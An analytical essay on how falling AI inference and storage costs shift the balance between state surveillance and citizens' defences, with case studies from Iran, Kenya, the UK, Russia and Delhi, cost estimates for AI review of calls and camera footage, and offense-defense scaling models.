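# Falling costs and the balance between state surveillance and citizens' defences

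## What is being contested between states and citizens, and what counts as offence and defence?

Governments watch people, identify them and restrict what they can read, for purposes that range from catching murderers to crushing opposition. People who object to this, or who have something to hide, encrypt their messages, cover their faces, write under invented names and find ways round blocked websites. Both sides depend on computers, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Most recently, the cost of running artificial intelligence (AI) models has fallen. These models can read text, transcribe speech and match faces without human supervision. Lower costs do not by themselves favour either side, because they help both the organiser who encrypts a message and the agency that wants to read it.

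### What a state may want

Nearly every part of the contest between states and citizens was present in Iran in the winter of 2025–26. When Iranians began protesting against their government in late December, the authorities sent some of them a text message noting their "presence at illegal gatherings" and advising them to stay away. *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (Irish Times, 2026, republished from The New York Times) reported that researchers had concluded the government most likely located these people through their phones. A protest organiser in Iran may carry a phone, use an account under an invented name and have a face that cameras can see. The state may want four things: to know whom she meets and where she goes, to know what she says, to know who she is, and to control what she can read.

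Her contacts and movements are the easiest to get. A mobile network has to know roughly where a phone is to deliver a call to it, and it records who called whom, when and for how long. This is metadata, meaning data about a communication other than its content. Iranians must register the identification numbers of their phones and SIM cards before they can use the national networks, so a location record can be traced to a name. An invented name on an account gives little protection if the user's phone has a registered SIM.

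A citizen's messages are harder for a state to read if she uses an app with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and the recipient's devices can undo. The company that runs the app cannot read the messages, and neither can anyone who taps the line. But the messages must be readable at the endpoint, the user's phone or computer. Iran's authorities can put spyware on phones to record private messages and copy files. Police elsewhere take the phone. Kenyan officers arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president, in July 2025 and returned his devices in September. His Samsung phone then opened without a password, though he says he never gave the police one. *Not Safe for Politics* (Citizen Lab, 2026), an analysis by a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces on the phone of extraction software made by Cellebrite, which sells such tools to police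 forces. The traces date from about two days when the police held the phone.

Deleting messages may not keep them from the police. Greater Manchester Police seized a woman's devices in 2025 over alleged pro-Palestinian activism and later took no further action against her. According to Kishtwari (2026), in *Revealed*, her conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, turned up in the evidence file of two other activists long after the messages had disappeared from the app. Statewatch (2026), in *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists*, reported that the Manchester force had used Cellebrite's systems to take messages from activists' phones. None of these cases required breaking the encryption.

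Identity is contested separately, because a state may have a person's picture or pseudonym without their name. Linking the two is called deanonymisation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes one instance. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. By the next day, police monitoring the internet had found a photograph of him and taken screenshots from a public channel on Telegram, a messaging service. A police report of 26 August recorded his name and home address. On 30 August officers arrested him at an underground station, and a court later fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros. Glukhin could not easily prove that the police had used facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. The European Court accepted that they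 had, because it saw no other explanation for the speed and the Russian government did not deny it.

Control over what people can read affects the whole population at once. Iran has banned Instagram, Telegram, WhatsApp and YouTube, and in a crisis it cuts the connection to the outside world. After airstrikes killed the country's Supreme Leader in 2026, connectivity fell to about 1% of its normal level, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks quoted in *offline by decree irans war on the internet* (Index on Censorship, 2026). A blackout on that scale causes enormous collateral damage, the term in censorship research for legitimate traffic that a censor blocks by mistake or has to sacrifice. Democracies also shut down the internet, on a smaller scale. *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described protesters looking for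 other ways to communicate as the government kept extending its suspension orders.

These aims also reinforce one another. Iran's censorship helps its surveillance because its ban on foreign platforms pushes people towards domestic services, which the state can monitor more easily.

### Surveillance, spying and the cost of listening

In *AI and Spying*, Bruce Schneier (2025), an American security technologist, distinguishes spying from surveillance, which matters for what AI changes. A private detective hired to spy on someone hides a microphone and reports what the person said. A detective hired to put the same person under surveillance reports where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought. Surveillance used to take about as much effort as spying, since somebody had to follow the target. Then phones began to record locations, payment cards recorded purchases and messaging services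 recorded contacts, all as a by-product of ordinary use, and cheap storage let companies and governments keep the records. Agencies can now search those records backwards in time and without a suspect in mind. Schneier gives the example of a query for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came on again an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. The query uses only metadata but comes close to revealing what the two people were doing, so the distinction between surveillance and spying is less clear than the detective example suggests.

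Spying did not get cheaper in the same way. The technology for tapping phones is old, American law already obliges phone companies to make tapping possible, and commercial spyware can break into a smartphone. But an officer still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them, and automatic filters for particular words were crude and easy to get round. Schneier argues that a shortage of human labour kept spying from becoming a mass activity, and that language models remove this shortage. An agency could ask a model who had discussed a given topic in the past month, who gives instructions that others pass on, or who is planning to attend a protest.

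He argues this from examples and does not measure how many hours agencies spent listening, so it is better treated as a strong conjecture about the main constraint. It fits a state that holds more recordings than its staff can hear. It fits less well where the state never obtains readable content, as with an end-to-end encrypted message in transit, because a model then has nothing to summarise. The later stages also still need labour, because officers have to visit the people identified. Mahdi Saremifar, a researcher with the digital rights group Holistic Resilience, told the reporters on the Iranian case that the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person "maybe a month later or two months later".

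When an agency replaces a human listener with an AI model, it pays for inference instead of a wage. Inference means running a trained model on new input, such as a message or a camera frame, whereas training is the large computation that produces the model beforehand. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) or a small piece of an image. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and a token covers about three quarters of an English word, so an hour of conversation comes to roughly 12,000 tokens. A person needs an hour to listen to it, while an agency using a model pays for the transcription, 12,000 tokens of input and a few hundred more for the summary.

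The cost also depends on how much computing power the model uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. Reading one suspect's correspondence closely may therefore cost far more per page than quickly scanning a million messages. Citizens can use these tools too, because some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can run such an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

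### Secrets that nobody bothered to find

Labour has protected more than private conversations. Much information about people is public, but finding the pieces and putting them together takes more effort than anyone will make. This protection is usually called practical obscurity. A comment on the forum essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives a harmless example from a game in which about fifty students each had to "kill" assigned targets, for instance with a toy gun. The commenter learned a target's name at nine in the morning, found out from Facebook what she was studying, looked up the timetable for that subject, guessed which lecture she could not skip, and caught her as she left it at ten. The commenter said this took only effort, and another player did the same thing faster.

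The essay applies the same reasoning to police work. American officers generally need a warrant to look at someone's phone records, but cost also restrains them. Reviewing the records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder would waste public servants' time on people who had nothing to do with it. If a model can review records for a small fraction of the cost, it may make sense to look at a hundred times as many. The legal rule that searches be "reasonable" developed when searching was expensive, and it would then have to do much more to limit searches. This argument is about incentives and includes no data on what police forces have done, but it explains why a fall in cost can change what people are exposed to even when no law changes and no new information is created.

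### What offence and defence mean here

Military scholars have long called the relation between the effort of breaking in and the effort of keeping out the offence-defence balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war, because each side has less reason to attack where technology favours the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An old rule of thumb for ground war is that an invader needs three times the defender's strength.

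Writers on computer security borrowed the concept and gave it several meanings. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds it used to mean the likelihood of conflict, the money spent, the damage attacks do, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Many people in the field believe that offence has the advantage, but there is no consensus, and published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by as much as a factor of a million. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance than who is ahead.

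The most workable way to define the balance between states and citizens is by relative cost, meaning how much one side must spend to defeat a given amount of spending by the other. Suppose a person spends £1 on hiding something and the state must spend £1,000 to uncover it. If new software cuts the state's cost to £10, the balance has moved a hundredfold towards offence, but defence still has the advantage because the state must spend ten times as much as the person. People who argue about whether AI "favours" surveillance often consider only the direction of change or only which side has the advantage. The effect of both sides' costs falling together is harder to work out, and formal models contradict the simple assumption that nothing changes.

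"Spending" includes time, inconvenience and danger as well as money. Some Iranians got round the blackout with Starlink, a satellite internet service, and rights groups say that its users now risk imprisonment or even the death penalty. Starlink is a countermeasure, meaning anything a person does to make being observed, identified or blocked harder. The equipment's price has not changed, but the government has made using it far more costly without any advance in technology. It also matters whether one counts the initial cost or the cost of each additional person. Once a state has paid for a camera network, it can watch one more person for very little, and once a programmer has written an encryption app, millions of people can copy it.

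Some of the advantages that textbooks give to defenders do not apply to citizens. Among the arguments Lohn collects for defence in cyber conflict is that defenders determine the digital terrain, as a company does when it designs its own network. Citizens seldom can, because their government licenses the phone companies, sets the rules for SIM cards and puts up the cameras. Lohn also lists an argument for offence that does apply to citizens, which is that attackers need only one success. A protester may leave her phone at home and wear a mask, and still give herself away with a payment card. Police in Delhi watched weeks of student protests in June and July 2026, and a student told Inzamam and Kar (2026, *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*) that officers picked people out from footage by their bags or the style of their masks.

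The state can be either attacker or defender. When it tries to read messages or identify people by their faces, it attacks and the citizen defends her privacy. In censorship, the state defends a barrier that the citizen tries to get through. The terms carry no moral judgement, and the roles can swap within minutes. An Iranian who installs a virtual private network, or VPN, to reach a blocked site is attacking the state's barrier. In 2023, researchers identified fake VPN apps, aimed at such users, that contained spyware able to log every keystroke. Anyone who installed one to get past the barrier exposed their own device to surveillance.

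### Who the two sides are

"The state" is shorthand for several bodies with separate budgets and rules. Citizen Lab cites an investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, which found that Kenya's intelligence service tapped phones without warrants and then tipped off criminal investigators, who repeated the surveillance with warrants. The software in the Mwangi case came from a private vendor, Cellebrite, which has limited control over its customers. Russian investigators allegedly kept using its tools after it announced that it had left Russia. Governments also defend the people they watch by sharing warnings about hackers and setting security standards. An agency that learns of a flaw in a popular phone can have it fixed or exploit it.

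"Citizens" covers dissidents, criminals and a large majority who are neither and who mostly accept their phones' default settings. Much monitoring serves purposes this majority supports. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* strongly supports the idea of a subway system that uses facial recognition to find and ban its most antisocial riders, and Citizen Lab grants that forensic tools like Cellebrite's have legitimate uses. The Delhi protests show how hard it is to separate such purposes from the monitoring of dissent. The police there had an AI-equipped van with eight cameras that matched faces against police databases in real time, and cameras from a project called "Safe City" lined the surrounding streets. *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* (Open Magazine, 2026) gave the police's count for 20 to 25 July, which included suspects in murder, sexual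 assault and robbery cases. The count doesn't show how many law-abiding students the system scanned or how many of its matches were wrong. When protesters planned to return in October, the same force gathered the organisers' personal details, followed their movements and checked hotel registers, according to *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

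## How much has the cost of watching people fallen?

East Germany shows how many people it took to watch a population without automation. When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the country's secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers among some 16 million inhabitants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), reporting a count by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, put that at about one person in a hundred. Adding the full-time officers brings the ratio to one in sixty or seventy. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the Stasi's records, the informers looked for anything that might endanger the state, which could include private opinions. Officers assigned them to so many workplaces, districts and individuals that the system came close to covering everyone. The same proportion of the United States population today would be about four million informers.

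An informer followed people, remembered what they said and judged whether it mattered. Technology has made each of these tasks cheaper, but at different times and by different amounts. The cost of judging fell most recently.

### Following

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it costs American federal agents to track one suspect's location for an hour. The paper was a response to a Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a man's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito had written, without giving figures, that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

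Bankston and Soltani estimated that an average FBI agent costs $50 an hour, based on about $131,000 a year in pay, benefits and allowances and about 2,600 hours of work. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent, so covert teams surround him and hand over to one another as he moves. Five agents, each in a car that costs $5 an hour to run, cost $275 an hour in total. With a radio beeper on the suspect's car, two agents in one vehicle can follow it.

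Agents who use a GPS tracker don't have to follow the target. Two agents spend an hour fitting the tracker and another hour removing it, with one working while the other keeps watch. Their time costs $200, and the tracking service costs another $40 a month. Phone companies could locate a customer without anyone fitting a tracker, and they charged police a fee for the location.

| Method | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour | How many times cheaper than five cars |
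|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 | 1 |
| Two agents in one car, with a beeper | $70,760 | $105 | 2.6 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 | 66 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | $1.19 | 231 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 | 770 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 | 6,160 |

In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a short summary for general readers, Soltani says that a day of GPS tracking costs $10 an hour and is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers. GPS tracking takes the same amount of agents' time for a day as for a month, so the saving grows as the surveillance gets longer.

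The paper, which argues for a legal test based on cost, uses phone companies' charges from 2009. It leaves out the price of equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing the data. An agency that tracked a thousand phones for 28 days at Sprint's rate would pay $30,000 and receive 672,000 hours of location data, which someone would then have to analyze.

### Storing

A state that records everyone can look back at what a suspect did before he came under suspicion, which it can't do by following him, provided it can afford to keep the recordings. In *Recording Everything* (2011), Villasenor, an electrical engineer writing for the Brookings Institution, predicted that authoritarian governments would be able to afford this within a few years. He based the forecast on the price of hard disks, which had fallen tenfold about every four years, from roughly $85,000 a gigabyte in 1984 to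 five cents in 2011.

Villasenor estimated that a year of one person's phone calls, at about two hours a day and 10 kilobits a second, took up 3.3 gigabytes and cost 17 cents to store. Storing a year of calls for the 15 million Syrians over the age of 14 would have cost $2.5 million, and he expected that to fall to about $25,000 by 2020. A year of locations for a million people, recorded every five minutes, fitted on about $50 worth of disk. The Chinese city of Chongqing was installing up to 500,000 cameras, and storing a year of their high-resolution footage would have cost $300 million. He expected that to fall to $3 million by 2020.

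Disk prices fell more slowly than he predicted. His trend implied a twentieth of a cent per gigabyte in 2020, but large drives still cost roughly two cents. At that price, storing a year of Syria's phone calls would cost about $1 million, forty times his forecast but still a small sum for a government. Storing Chongqing's footage would cost nearly $120 million a year, or about $10 per resident instead of the 25 cents he predicted, so the city would have good reason to delete old video or keep it at lower quality. The forecast therefore held for calls and locations but failed for high-resolution video.

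A large archive of people's movements now exists in a democracy. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, the American company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month and keeps the results in a nationwide database that police can search. Villasenor had expected privacy debates to restrain surveillance in democracies, and cited Toronto, which kept number-plate data for 72 hours.

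He also knew that, besides disks, an archive needs somebody to collect the data and make them searchable. Libya had already faced a version of this problem. After Muammar Gaddafi's government lost Tripoli in 2011, reporters found that its security service had been capturing 30 to 40 million minutes of phone conversation a month. Listening to 40 million minutes, or about 667,000 hours, would have taken some 4,000 people working full time, in a country of about six million.

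### Understanding

A language model can now do most of that listening. An hour of conversation is 12,000 tokens, and a good small model in early 2026 cost ten cents per million tokens, so reading it costs about a tenth of a cent. Transcription costs more. If it costs one cent an hour, the total is about 1.1 cents, compared with $50 for an hour of an FBI agent's time. Processing Libya's monthly haul would then cost about $7,500.

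The same calculation for a whole country gives a larger but still affordable figure. Villasenor counted 59 million Iranians over the age of 14. If each of them talked for two hours a day, as his storage figure allows, transcribing and reading every call would cost about $480 million a year. At a more plausible quarter of an hour a day, it would cost $60 million, or less if the system processed each call between two Iranians only once. Transcription makes up nine tenths of these totals and its price is an assumption, so the result could easily be a few times higher or lower. The estimate also excludes calls the state cannot hear, such as those with end-to-end encryption.

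Video involves far more data. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worked out the cost of watching every camera in the United States, as part of an argument that AI favours mass surveillance. The sum, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, has only a few steps:

- The country has 100 million surveillance cameras.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a system that looks at one frame every ten seconds processes 3.15 million frames per camera.
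- At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces 3.15 billion tokens a year.
- At ten cents per million tokens, each camera costs $315 a year, and all of them together cost $31.5 billion, which he rounds to $30 billion.

For comparison, paying guards $50 an hour to watch the same cameras would cost about $4.4 trillion a year, if each guard could watch ten screens at once.

The result depends heavily on the frame rate and the price. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 models in the same month. The lowest was one cent per million input tokens, and the median was just under fifty cents. The table gives the yearly bill for all 100 million cameras at these prices.

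| One frame every | At $0.01 per million tokens | At $0.10 | At $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | $32 billion | $315 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 10 seconds | $3.2 billion | $31.5 billion | $158 billion |
| minute | $0.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $26 billion |
| 10 minutes | $0.05 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

The left-hand column is probably too optimistic, because the models sold at one cent are very small and may not be able to read images. The right frame rate depends on the purpose. Someone walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in the ten seconds between frames, and can cross a doorway camera's narrow view in that time. A frame every second would catch him at ten times the cost. But most of the time nothing moves in front of most cameras, and simple motion detection can discard those frames before a language model processes them. If it discards nine in ten, a frame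 every second costs no more than Patel's original figure. His sum also leaves out the text the model writes. A 50-token note on each frame, at four times the input price, would add a fifth to the cost.

It is unclear whether anyone could buy this much computing at list price. The estimate implies about six quadrillion tokens a week. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, carried 164 trillion a week in October 2026, one thirty-seventh as much, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). OpenRouter is only part of the market, but a government that wanted to watch every camera would be paying for new data centres. However, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's costs and capabilities.

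### How fast the price is falling

Patel expects the $30 billion bill to fall to $3 billion in 2027 and about $3 million in 2030, because he assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. Measurements of the fall in price differ widely, mainly because researchers measure different things.

The fastest falls appear when researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. Using this method in 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method and found a five- to tenfold fall each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*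 (2026) also estimated very roughly five to ten times, but acknowledged that the 2025 data were not ideal evidence, because developers may train models to do well on the tests. By September 2026 Epoch AI was reporting a thirteenfold yearly fall.

Economists who track the whole market estimate much slower price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It estimates that the price of a model of constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or by roughly 30% to 60% depending on how measurement error is treated. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when strong, cheap new models went on sale, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell faster, by about 70% a year, also through new models and not through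 price cuts on old ones. Du found that list prices for the cheapest class of models, not adjusted for quality, halved every 1.1 years, but prices within that class varied so much that the trend fits them poorly.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Patel's $31.5 billion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13 times | $1 million |
| Patel's assumption | 10 times | $3 million |
| Lower end for Gundlach and colleagues | 5 times | $50 million |
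| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3 times | $255 million |
| Du, cheapest models | 1.9 times | $2.5 billion |
| Zhu | 1.7 times | $4.1 billion |

The fixed-score method suits surveillance in one respect, because a government that wants notes on camera footage needs only the cheapest model that is good enough. But it shows the steepest price falls for abilities that were recently rare and expensive, as GPT-4's were in 2023. Once small models have the same abilities, the price can fall only as fast as the price of small models. Patel's estimate starts at that point. Epoch AI's own table includes a small Google model that cost seven cents per million tokens in October 2024. If prices fell tenfold a year, a model as good as that one would have cost about a quarter of a cent by March 2026, but the cheapest of Du's 318 models cost one cent.

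There may also be a limit to how small a capable model can be. Epoch AI's February article argued that below some size a model probably cannot be generally capable, however well its developers train it, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. All the estimates are for text, and Zhu explicitly excludes images and video, so nobody has measured the trend that Patel's estimate needs. For a job that small models can already do, a two- to threefold fall in cost each year seems a safer assumption than a tenfold one. That would put the 2030 bill between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion. The United States could afford this, but it is a hundred to a thousand times more than Patel's rate implies. A government might also spend the savings on more frames or more careful analysis instead of cutting its budget.

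### Costs missing from the estimate

Patel's figure covers only the models. The government would first have to get the pictures, and households, shops and landlords own many of the cameras. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023), an article in *Law & Society Review*, describes how civilians buy and install devices such as Amazon's Ring doorbell, and how the state regularly seeks the data. Each request takes time, and an owner may refuse. These obstacles are far smaller in a city like Chongqing, where the authorities run the network themselves.

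Sending the images is a smaller problem. A 100-kilobyte image every ten seconds adds up to about 315 gigabytes a year per camera, which an ordinary home connection can carry. All 100 million cameras together would send about eight terabits a second, so the receiving end would need its own large network. Continuous video at the one megabit per second that Villasenor assumed for a basic camera would need more than twelve times as much bandwidth.

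The cameras would also have to work as one system, although they come from many makers and use different formats, clocks and passwords. The Flaw describes how Flock's software matches number plates against a database and sends officers alerts, with directions, in seconds. Flock's task is narrower, because it supplies its own cameras and looks mainly for one kind of object. Connecting other people's cameras and maintaining the connections takes technicians, whose wages do not fall with the price of tokens.

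False alarms could also be expensive. A frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras makes 864 billion frames a day. A false alarm on one frame in a million would mean 864,000 false alarms a day. Sending two officers to each for half an hour would take 108,000 officers working eight hours a day and cost about $16 billion a year at $50 an hour, half as much as the models. Many of these alarms would repeat the same mistake from the same camera, so fewer visits would be needed. The agency could also reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

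Surveillance mistakes also harm the people who are wrongly stopped or arrested. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), a September opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes police in Arkansas detaining a couple with a baby at gunpoint after a plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. In another case, which The Flaw attributes to Flock's system, a federal judge approved a $35,000 settlement between a man named Upchurch and the officer who arrested him.

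A government that cares less about mistakes can save much of this money. Iran's text messages to suspected protesters cost almost nothing to send, and a warning still frightens someone who receives it by mistake.

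## When does a fall in cost help the watcher, and when the watched?

A government that can watch someone for a tenth of last year's price may end up watching a hundred times as many people, or the same number as before. Besides the price, the outcome depends on who is not already being watched, how those people respond, and whether they can buy the same cheap computing.

### Who is worth watching

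An agency that cares about its budget watches a person when it expects to gain more than it spends. The expected gain is the chance that the person is involved in a plot, multiplied by the value of uncovering it. In an example with invented numbers, a country has ten million adults and its security service would pay $10 million to uncover a plot. The service sorts people into four groups.

| Group | People | Chance that a given member is plotting | Most the service would pay to watch one member for a year |
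|---|---|---|---|
| Known suspects | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| Their associates | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $5,000 |
| People who go to protests | 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $200 |
| Everyone else | 9,479,000 | 1 in 2 million | $5 |

If watching costs $10,000 per person a year, the service watches only the 1,000 suspects and spends $10 million. At $1,000 it adds the associates, watching 21,000 people for $21 million. At $100 it adds the protesters, watching 521,000 people for $52 million. At $10 it watches the same people for about $5 million. At $1 it watches the whole country for $10 million.

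Real populations don't divide neatly into four groups, so the number of people watched would grow more smoothly. But the example shows why an agency's budget is a poor guide to how many people it watches, and why most citizens might notice no change through several price cuts and then all come under surveillance at once.

Now suppose one of the associates adopts a countermeasure that makes her ten times as expensive to watch. When the usual price is $1,000, watching her costs $10,000, and the service leaves her alone. When the usual price falls to $100, watching her costs $1,000. This tenfold fall cancels the effect of her countermeasure, so the service watches her again although she takes as much trouble as before.

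She would do better with a method that puts obstacles other than computing costs in the agency's way. Hopper and Vasserman (2006), in *On the Effectiveness of k-Anonymity Against Traffic Analysis and Surveillance*, give two examples: the price of a warrant and the risk of getting caught breaking into a computer. If an officer has to seize a phone at a cost of $2,000, free computing won't lower that cost. The service would still pay it for the associate, but not for a protester, who is worth only $200 to it. Such obstacles protect the many people of slight interest to the state but do little for the few it badly wants.

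A countermeasure can also backfire. Suppose the service isn't watching a particular protester in the year when the rate is $1,000. She then adopts the countermeasure that makes her ten times as expensive to watch, which plotters are a hundred times as likely as other protesters to use. The service's estimate of the chance that she is a plotter rises to about 1 in 500, so watching her is now worth $20,000 to it and costs only $10,000. If plotters were only twice as likely to use the method, the value of watching her would rise to just $400, and the service would still not watch her. Her protection therefore depends partly on how many harmless people use the same method.

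### Gaps that run out

The associate's side stood still while the state's costs fell. Often both sides get cheaper tools together, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attacker and defender both put in more. They start from a contest success function, a formula that takes each side's investment and gives the attacker's expected success. One of their examples concerns flaws in software. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defenders haven't found and fixed it. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort finds A of them, the defenders' effort finds D, and both search at random. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

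E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed the total. The fraction is the share that the defenders missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case in which both sides make the same effort. The table shows this case for a program with 100 flaws, and the last column applies the same formula to a richer attacker.

| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes ten times the effort |
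|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws, but later it helps the defender, who has by then found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The table's last column matters for citizens because they nearly always face a richer opponent. Ten times the effort gives the attacker ten times as many usable flaws near the top of the table and almost no advantage near the bottom.

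The pattern appears when four conditions hold: full cover at any one point stops the attack there, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can find a poorly covered point before then, and the attack as a whole can succeed only if it succeeds somewhere. The third condition held in 1940 for France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along part of its eastern border. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have favoured France.

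Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, ten missiles score five hits and a thousand score five hundred. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

Citizens' security therefore depends heavily on whether the list of things they must protect is limited. They come closest to full protection for messages in transit, because an app that encrypts everything by default leaves no unprotected messages to find, and its keys can be long enough to withstand extra computing power. Protection for phone software is less certain. The formula assumes that no new flaws appear, but updates keep adding them, so much depends on whether phone makers, perhaps with AI tools, find flaws faster than they create them.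 Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a flaw as a single defender, so a student with no budget benefits from whatever Apple or Google spends.

She has no such help in hiding the traces she leaves when she crosses a city, and her position there looks more like the ship's. Suppose she leaves 20 traces a day, on cameras, phone masts and payment terminals, and hides nine in ten, so that two are exposed. When the city has installed more sensors and she leaves 200, 20 are exposed even if she still hides nine in ten, and one may be enough to identify her.

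The state can also be the side that fills the gaps. Where there are few cameras, people who know where they are can avoid them. Each new camera closes a route, and a city that puts one on every street and checks every frame has closed them all, unless a disguise works. Censors find it harder to close every route, because people can keep opening new ones to a blocked site. To stop them completely, the state has to cut the internet connection, as Iran did.

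### The same price cut for rich and poor

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of a fall in the cost of training AI. Training a program to classify a standard collection of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect is that someone with $5 could now do what had previously taken more than $1,000. The performance effect is that someone who still had $1,000 could train a better program than before. Since both happen at once, small spenders keep gaining abilities that large spenders had earlier, while the large spenders move on to new ones.

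Pilz and colleagues' model covers training, but the distinction is also useful for inference. At ten cents per million tokens, a citizen who spends $5 a month gets 50 million tokens, and an agency that spends $5 million gets 50 trillion. After a tenfold price cut both get ten times as many, so the agency still has a million times as many as she does, but it has more use for the extra tokens. Two hours of talk a day comes to about 720,000 tokens a month, so even before the cut the citizen could have a model check a transcript of everything she said nearly seventy times. The agency could have a model read the same amount once for each of about 69 million people. After the cut it could read each of them ten times as closely, while she would have nothing more to check.

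That comparison looks bad for citizens, but for many jobs a better model adds little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is face recognition, where the best systems already made only about one error in a thousand on a set of visa photographs. As large spenders approach a ceiling, the access effect lets smaller ones catch up. This helps a citizen who wants a model to translate a banned article, because she only needs a good enough translation. It also increases the number of organisations that can afford to watch her. A town's police force can match faces about as well as a national agency, and a government as short of listeners as Libya's was in 2011 can now afford to process the calls it records.

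In other jobs, no fixed level of performance is enough, because one side's program works directly against the other's. Pilz and colleagues mention share trading and court cases, where a slight lead can bring most of the reward. Suppose a dissident uses a model to rewrite her posts so that a police model can't recognise her style. Her model has to beat the police model, however good hers is in absolute terms. She also can't test the disguise properly unless she can run a model as strong as the police's.

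Open-weight models narrow this gap by letting her use a system she could never have paid to train. She can run it on her own computer, so no company holds drafts that the police could request. But the police can download the same model and run thousands of copies. Pilz and colleagues expect large spenders to keep this advantage in quantity even if performance reaches a ceiling. They also found that the biggest developers had raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead, whereas equal price cuts alone would have preserved it.

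### Watching one person to see fifty

So far we have priced the surveillance of each person separately, but watching one person also exposes others. In *The Economics of Mass Surveillance and the Questionable Value of Anonymous Communications* (2006), Danezis and Wittneben measured how much. They used the archives of mailing lists that a large international political network had used since 2003. They counted someone as a member of a list after five messages, which also excluded spammers, leaving 2,338 people on 373 lists. They assumed that an eavesdropper who watches any member of a list sees all its traffic and learns who belongs to it.

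If the eavesdropper already knew who belonged to which list, she could start with the person on the most lists and then keep adding whoever was on the most lists she couldn't yet see. Watching about 8% of the people this way revealed everything, and watching about 3%, or some 70 people, revealed 80% of the links between people and lists. An eavesdropper who knew only how many messages each person sent, as she might if they used an anonymity service, had to watch about 30%, or 700 people, to see the same share of links. Knowing the structure of the network therefore saved her as much as a tenfold fall in the cost of watching each person. This is one reason metadata are valuable to a state that can't read messages.

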